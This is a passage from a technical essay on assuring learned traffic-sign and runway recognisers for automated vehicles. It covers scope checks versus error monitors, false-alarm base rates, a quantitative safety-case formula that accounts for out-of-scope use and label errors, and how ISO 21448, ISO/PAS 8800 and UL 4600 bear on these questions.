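If 1% of test inputs are out of scope, and the model errs on 40% of those and 0.5% of the rest, the overall error rate is 0.9% and the variance is 0.0089. A perfect scope check would remove the out-of-scope inputs and lower the variance to 0.0050. The reduction therefore depends on how many out-of-scope inputs the researchers included and how hard they were. Rejecting difficult in-scope images would also lower the variance, so the reduction can't be converted into a detection rate. Still, this experiment seems to be the closest published studies have come to testing the wrapper's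 scope check as part of the whole.

### Out of scope, or wrong?

Researchers also disagree about what a monitor should flag. If the German recogniser reads an American stop sign correctly, a scope check should still raise an alarm, because nobody has tested the recogniser on American signs. The same alarm would be false if it came from an error monitor, which is meant to detect wrong outputs. If the recogniser misreads an ordinary German sign, the error monitor should raise an alarm and the scope check should not.

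Guérin and colleagues prefer the error monitor. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tried to settle this by giving each target its own monitor. They trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each of three monitors could reject an image.

- The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the operational design domain.
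- The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images.
- The third compared internal values from the last layer before the output with the ranges that had occurred in correct detections.

They call the third an "out-of-model-scope" monitor. "Model scope" here means the set of inputs on which the model is right, which differs from the target application scope. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The figures below are calculated from their published rates.

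| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better than that, and the third caught nearly twice as many. When two or more monitors work together, the errors caught by each nearly add up. Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other, but unrelated alarms would produce the same pattern. If the three monitors raised alarms independently, they would together catch about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% they did catch. With all three in use, the system rejects two images in five,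 and the error rate on the rest falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues say that this loses too much availability for safety-critical use.

This evidence isn't enough to call the first monitor a failure. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the specified approach, and the table doesn't show how accurately it does this. The scoring also penalizes the monitor for rejecting an image from outside the approach if the detector happened to get that image right.

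The second monitor has a clearer problem, since it rejected 18% of the images that the first monitor had accepted. With the limit of 1% per property that Dario and colleagues give as an example, it should have rejected at most 4% of familiar images. The new runways were evidently different enough to cause many more rejections. So even for the false alarm rate, the half of the test that they can measure, engineers need in-scope data from places that the detector's developers did not use.

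A second experiment added five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The corruption did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the first monitor could not detect it.

| Test images | Errors without monitors | Image properties: rejected / errors caught | Internal values: rejected / errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% / 76% | 14% / 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
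| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 22% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

The image monitor rejected every image with defocus blur, including the 58% that the detector had handled correctly. That is a good result if the monitor is meant to flag unusual inputs, but not if it is meant to flag errors. Dario and colleagues consider such losses of correctly handled images acceptable because these corruptions are rare. Badly defocused cameras may be rare, but fog is more common, and in medium fog the detector had correctly handled three quarters of the images that the monitor rejected.

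Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the image monitor rejected the same share of images as it did without corruption. The monitor would have had an almost perfect detection rate in a test that used only noise and the two stronger levels of defocus blur.

The noise results are the best argument against relying on an error monitor alone. The third monitor had learned what internal values look like when the detector is right, but under strong noise it caught only 6% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 13%. Developers can calibrate an error monitor only on inputs for which they know the correct answers, so it has the same gap in its evidence as the model it supervises.

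Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on a classifier's internal values or confidence don't establish whether an input comes from a different distribution. Dario and colleagues classify most of these detectors as error monitors, whatever their inventors called them. If both are right, much of the published work on out-of-distribution detection is about the wrapper's in-scope error bound and has little to do with scope.

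For the wrapper, at least, engineers can settle the dispute by judging its two parts separately. The decision tree estimates how often in-scope outputs are wrong, so they should judge the tree against actual errors. Outside the scope, the error rate is unknown even when an output happens to be correct, so they should judge the scope check by whether it detects out-of-scope inputs, and report the effects of its false alarms separately.

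### Why most alarms are false

Suppose engineers did somehow establish that a check detects 95% of outsiders and raises a false alarm for 5% of in-scope inputs. In their worked example, Kläs and colleagues put the share of out-of-scope inputs at 0.05%, a figure that engineers might estimate from the fleet's past locations and images and from how often signs have changed. Out of a million inputs:

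| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 49,975 | 50,450 |
| No alarm | 25 | 949,525 | 949,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 475 of the 50,450 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. A robotaxi that passes 400 signs a day would raise about 20 false alarms a day and encounter a sign that is actually out of scope once every five days. Passengers and following drivers would soon notice if it slowed down for every alarm.

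The check is still useful because it reduces the share of outsiders from 0.05% of all inputs to 0.0026% of those without an alarm, about one in 38,000. But that benefit depends on the 95% detection rate, which the alarms can't confirm. At a detection rate of 50%, the check would raise 50,225 alarms instead of 50,450, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The operator could have people examine every alarm and count the real outsiders, but to find out how many the check had missed, they would also have to label a very large number of accepted inputs. If a safety target relies on an unmeasured detection rate, that part of it has no statistical support.

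AUROC does not reflect the base rate problem, because it does not depend on how rare outsiders are or on any particular threshold. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores follow two normal distributions of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detects about 75% of outsiders. If the engineers allow only 0.05% false alarms, so that false alarms are about as common as outsiders, it detects only about 17% of outsiders. Roughly one alarm in seven is then correct, which passengers might tolerate.

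### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to decide whether a scope check deserves any credit could ask the engineers for the following.

- A written rule for deciding whether a given image is in scope, and a trial in which two people applied it independently to the same images. If they often disagree, nobody can measure either rate.
- The false alarm rate on in-scope data from streets, months and cameras that the developers did not use, with the number of different physical signs as well as the number of images.
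- A separate detection rate for each kind of outsider, with the number of independent examples and a lower confidence bound. The report should name the worst result.
- The reasons for choosing those outsiders, and a list of the ones that the developers also used for tuning. Someone outside the team should have supplied at least one kind that the developers had never seen.
- Both rates at the threshold that the vehicle will actually use, fixed before the test.
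- An estimate of how common outsiders are, with a low and a high value, and the number of true and false alarms per vehicle per day that follow from each.
- Two counts of what the check let through: inputs that were out of scope, and outputs that were wrong.
- A new test whenever the engineers retrain the recogniser or change the camera.
- A plan for labelling random inputs that the check accepted on the road, including how many, how often, and what number of missed outsiders would lead the operator to stop relying on it.

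## Counting scope compliance in a safety case

Before a robotaxi may drive, someone has to decide whether the combined evidence about its components is enough. Engineers increasingly do this in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They start from a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in its district", and break it into smaller claims, such as "the vehicle stops at stop signs", until a test report or analysis can support each one.

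The UK offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Aerospace, defence and vehicle makers use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the common criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

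Kläs and colleagues reviewed proposed safety cases for learned components and found that the quantitative part relied mainly on test results, while runtime monitoring and data quality were described only qualitatively, if at all. They combined these with scope compliance in a single calculation.

### A target for missed stop signs

Their example builds on the test of 100,000 stop sign images, with the same target of at most 0.2% at 99.99% confidence. A missed stop sign now counts as a failure only if the component does not mark it as doubtful.

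Existing safety standards set no such probabilities for software, because software does the same thing every time it gets the same input. But a learned component will almost certainly still have some faults, and engineers can estimate how often inputs that trigger them will occur on the road.

The target has to come from the vehicle as a whole. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If that number were one, and the vehicle passed 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the target miss rate per sign would be 1/500, or 0.002. Hawkins then turns this target into a requirement on single images that the component detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

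A target of 0.2% is lenient. A robotaxi that meets 40 stop signs a day could miss one every twelve days or so without warning, so other parts of the system, such as a map that lists stop signs, would have to catch most of these failures.

Let *u* be the upper bound on the miss rate from the test and *p* the share of uses that are out of scope. Let *d* be the share of in-scope misses that the component marks as doubtful, and *e* the share of out-of-scope uses that a scope check detects. If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, then

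P(unmarked failure) ≤ *u*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *e*).

The right-hand side must not exceed 0.002. The table shows the highest *u* that this allows, with the approximate number of misses in a test of 100,000 stop sign images.

| What the sum includes | Allowed *u* | Misses allowed | Allowed *u* if 0.1% of labels are wrong | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 148 | 0.10% | 63 |
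| Out-of-scope use of 0.05% | 0.15% | 105 | 0.05% | 25 |
| The same, with failure detection | 0.21% | 160 | 0.11% | 75 |
| The same, with a position check as well | 0.25% | 190 | 0.15% | 105 |

In the first row, organisational measures ensure that the component is never used out of scope, so *p* is zero. In the second, *p* is 0.0005, and the allowed rate falls to (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

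For the third row, Kläs and colleagues assume that a runtime monitor marks 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. The lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 30%, so they use *d* = 0.30. The allowed rate rises to 0.0015/(0.9995 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0021.

In the last row, half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and a satellite position check detects 99% of those. This makes *e* = 0.495 and leaves an undetected out-of-scope share of about 0.025%. The allowed rate becomes (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505)/(0.9995 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0025.

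The paper's own formula has *u*(1 − *p* − *d*) where the product *u*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is correct. The monitor can mark an in-scope miss only when the input is in scope, so the formula should subtract *ud*(1 − *p*) rather than *ud*. The excess is *udp*, which is 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.0005, or 3 in 10 million, too little to change any figure in the table. With a very good monitor and a larger *p*, 1 − *p* − *d* could become negative. Kläs and colleagues rule this out by requiring *d* to be no larger than 1 − *p*, a condition the product does not need.

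Wrong labels reduce the allowed rate because a missed stop sign counts as a correct answer if the label also omits the sign. Images that confuse people probably confuse the recogniser too, so Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a miss. With 0.1% of labels wrong, this lowers the allowed rate in every row by 0.001, twice as much as out-of-scope use does. Halving the labelling errors would therefore help about as much as eliminating out-of-scope use, and would probably be far easier.

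The example also has a sample-size problem, because a recogniser good enough to pass gives the engineers fewer misses on which to test the monitor. A recogniser that missed 200 of 100,000 signs would have an upper bound of about 0.26% and fail in every row. If it missed only 50 and the monitor marked 21 of them, the observed share would again be 42%, but the lower bound would be only about 18%. The engineers may therefore need many more images to test the monitor than to test the recogniser.

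### How out-of-scope use exhausts the target

Without a scope check or failure detection, the allowed rate is (0.002 − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

| Out-of-scope share *p* | Allowed *u* | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 148 |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | about 105 |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | about 63 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | about 25 |
| 0.19% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.20% | 0% | No result is good enough |

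Once *p* reaches 0.2%, even a recogniser that never errs in scope can't meet the target, and more test images won't help. The engineers have to detect or prevent some of the out-of-scope uses, or extend the scope with new data and a new test.

So much depends on *p*, and Kläs and colleagues say that engineers usually cannot derive it from statistics alone. Fleet records and past sign changes help, but the estimate also needs expert judgement, which should be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level.

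A bound at 99.99% confidence is feasible for location. If 8 of 100,000 independently logged stop signs stood outside Germany, the upper bound on that share would be about 0.025%. There is no comparable sample for the introduction of a new stop sign design, which depends on what a ministry decides in the next few years. An expert who claims 99.99% confidence should be wrong about once in 10,000 such judgements, and it is hard to see how anyone could have the track record to show that.

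A wrong judgement can matter more than the test's sampling error. Suppose the experts put *p* at 0.05%, the recogniser barely passes with a *u* of 0.15%, and the true *p* is 0.15%. The bound on the failure probability is then 0.3%, which is 1.5 times the target, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

The out-of-scope share also grows as the test gets older, so Kläs and colleagues treat it as a function of time. If *p* starts at 0.05% and rises by 0.03 percentage points a year, a recogniser with a *u* of 0.12% meets the target for one year. After that, the safety case no longer holds unless the engineers run a new test on recent images or find a better way to detect out-of-scope use.

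The position check misses about half of the out-of-scope uses, mostly those involving new designs and changed surroundings. A similarity check such as SafeML might catch some of these, but its detection rate is unknown, so Kläs and colleagues keep it as a last line of defence and don't count it in the sum.

Giving the similarity check no credit makes little difference in this example, since even a perfect check would raise the allowed rate only from 0.25% to 0.29%. It matters much more when *p* is larger. If *p* were 0.4%, with the same position check, the undetected share would be 0.202%, and no test result could meet the target. The engineers could then make the case appear to meet it by assuming that the similarity check catches half of the rest, and they would be most tempted to rely on this unmeasured detection rate when the whole case depends on it.

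### What the vehicle does with a bad estimate

In the sum, a missed sign that the component marks as doubtful no longer counts as a failure. That is reasonable only if the vehicle then does something useful. Kläs and colleagues list several options:

- switch to a second channel with a less capable but proven algorithm;
- slow down;
- ask a human driver to take over;
- perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

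If the response prevents harm in only 90% of cases, *d* should fall from 0.30 to 0.27. The available responses also depend on the vehicle. A robotaxi, for example, has no driver to hand over to.

The sum also ignores needless warnings. Engineers measure *u* and *d* on images that contain a stop sign, so a monitor that marked every output as doubtful would have a *d* of 100%. Any recogniser would then meet the target if *p* was below 0.2%, and the vehicle would hesitate at every junction. Hawkins treats false detections of stop signs as a hazard because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly.

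A threshold sets the balance between missed errors and needless warnings. In the invented calibration of the robotaxi's recogniser, the wrapper's bounds ranged from 0.23% for near signs in dry weather to 3.4% for signs on rainy nights. With the same mix of conditions and 400 signs a day, three possible thresholds would have these effects.

| Mark the output if its bound exceeds | Signs marked per day | Errors marked | Error rate on the rest |
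|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 0 of 47 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 38 | 15 of 47 | 0.20% |
| 0.5% | 129 | 35 of 47 | 0.10% |

Passengers would not tolerate hard braking 129 times a day, but they would not notice the vehicle looking up 129 signs on its map. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for a mild response and a high one for a drastic response.

Out-of-scope use limits how low the threshold can go, because the wrapper's combined bound cannot be lower than *p*. If *p* rises to 0.3%, the bound for near signs in dry weather rises from 0.23% to 0.53%, and a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5% then marks every sign it passes.

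*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation to compare the benefits of different ways of using an uncertainty estimate. In its example, one vehicle follows another at 60 to 80 km/h, and the gap the follower needs depends on how hard the leader can brake. A learned component estimates the road's grip under the leader's tyres. The dangerous error is to underestimate the grip, because the system then also underestimates how hard the leader can brake, and the follower drives too close.

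The simplest design that uses runtime uncertainty replaces the estimate with the worst case whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Alternatively, the component can supply the uncertainty for every possible grip value, so the controller can choose a value just cautious enough to meet the threshold. Either design can also use a threshold that depends on the situation. Groß and colleagues accepted an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 when a human was supervising and 1 in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average gaps were as follows.

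| Design | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| One uncertainty figure, fixed before release | 13.7 m |
| Replace doubtful estimates, fixed threshold | 12.6 m |
| Replace doubtful estimates, threshold varies | 12.3 m |
| Choose a cautious value, fixed threshold | 10.6 m |
| Choose a cautious value, threshold varies | 10.4 m |

The best design shortened the gap by 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, closer to a human driver's, the reduction was only 13%. In these results, choosing a cautious threshold saved about 2 metres, while adapting the threshold to the situation saved 0.3 metres or less, although Groß and colleagues emphasise the benefit of adapting it. They also warn engineers against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less protection than it should, which the functional safety standard ISO 26262 forbids.

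The simulation assumed that the component knew its own uncertainty exactly. A wrapper that counts errors would need about 9.2 million independent, error-free cases for each leaf of its tree to support a bound of 1 in a million at 99.99% confidence. Scope is an even bigger obstacle because an out-of-scope share of 0.05% is 500 times the stricter threshold, so a controller that took it into account would always fall back on the worst case. A wrapper seems unable to meet thresholds this strict unless the engineers can almost completely rule out use outside the scope.

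### What the standards require

ISO 21448 is one of three documents particularly relevant to an automated vehicle with learned perception. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm that occurs when nothing is broken but the system's design can't cope with some situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and requires developers to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. For example, a new traffic sign that the recogniser misreads is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody notices the error.

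ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It explains that detailed requirements are not possible, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It therefore sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Developers must also plan to collect data from the field and re-evaluate the argument periodically during operation. These steps suit an out-of-scope share that grows over time. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

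According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define the component's input space and report any part of it where the component does not meet its safety requirements. The vehicle's designers can then add protection for those inputs. In Hawkins's worked example, a pre-processing step rejects images that are too dark, too noisy, or from a damaged camera, and can trigger a safe state. These checks cover image quality, so a clear picture of an unfamiliar sign would pass them.

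The same example shows how easily a scope gap can arise. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers compare the cameras and remove signs that do not apply in Britain, but the images still lack the British signs that Germany doesn't have. In the sum by Kläs and colleagues, each of these missing signs would add to *p*.

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) does not rely on a person to intervene in the driving. The standard requires a safety case built from explicit claims. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included extensive lists of prompts for safety case writers, which make a team less likely to forget conditions such as fog or roadworks.

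The three documents overlap, so a robotaxi developer could use all of them. ISO 21448 is the most useful for finding hazardous situations, ISO/PAS 8800 for the learned component, and UL 4600 for the safety case of the whole vehicle. None of them seems to prescribe an acceptable out-of-scope share or a method for calculating one. The sum by Kläs and colleagues could fill that gap in any of the three.

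### The case against a single number

Many safety engineers doubt that a single probability can show that a system is safe enough. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes acceptance criteria for automated driving as based on the idea that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

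One objection is that engineers who have met a target have no reason to reduce risk further. For example, a cheap lens heater might halve the misses in winter, but if the recogniser already meets the 0.2% target, the calculation gives them no reason to fit it. British regulators use a principle that does provide one, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines it as reducing risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit.

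ALARP has the opposite weakness, since a team may do everything practicable and still produce a component that misses too many stop signs. Kläs and colleagues therefore want a safety case to contain two separate arguments, that the component meets a fixed target and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The target could come from a rule that a technical system must not noticeably raise people's overall risk of death, or from a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

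The two arguments need different work. Jöckel and colleagues use software to find labels that are probably wrong, which people then check and correct. This reduces labelling errors as far as is practicable, but some remain. Kläs and colleagues think that removing nearly all of them would usually be unreasonably expensive, so the remainder has to be included in the sum. A similarity check seems to fit best in the ALARP argument, where it is worth having if it catches any out-of-scope inputs at an acceptable false alarm rate, and nobody has to invent a detection rate for it.

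A second objection is that the number seems more certain than it is. The test bound and the detection bound each hold with 99.99% confidence, so both hold together with at least 99.98% confidence. But that figure covers only sampling error, not possible errors in the experts' estimate of *p* or in the assumption that the test images represent German streets.

More elaborate statistics don't remove this dependence. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that learned components need probabilistic claims, and they break targets for the whole system down into targets for its components. They estimate the probability of a wrong classification from how often each kind of input occurs in use and how well the classifier copes with small changes to it. This estimate uses more information than a simple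 error count, but somebody still has to know which inputs will occur in use. The Bayesian network in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* can update a safety argument as the weather changes, but not when a new sign appears.

The sum is still useful, although these objections are reasons not to treat it as a verdict. Without it, few people would notice that a 0.1% labelling error matters more than a 0.05% out-of-scope share, or that a better recogniser can't compensate for a *p* of 0.2%. A reviewer could read a purely qualitative argument that mentions all three problems and still not know which matters most.

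Engineers can also use the sum without knowing *p*. Suppose the recogniser misses 60 of 100,000 correctly labelled stop signs, which gives a *u* of about 0.094%. With no credit for runtime checks, the recogniser meets the target if *p* is at most about 0.106%. The safety case can state that limit as a condition. A reviewer then has to judge whether at most about one in a thousand stop sign encounters will be out of scope, and the operator knows that the fleet has to keep measuring that rate.
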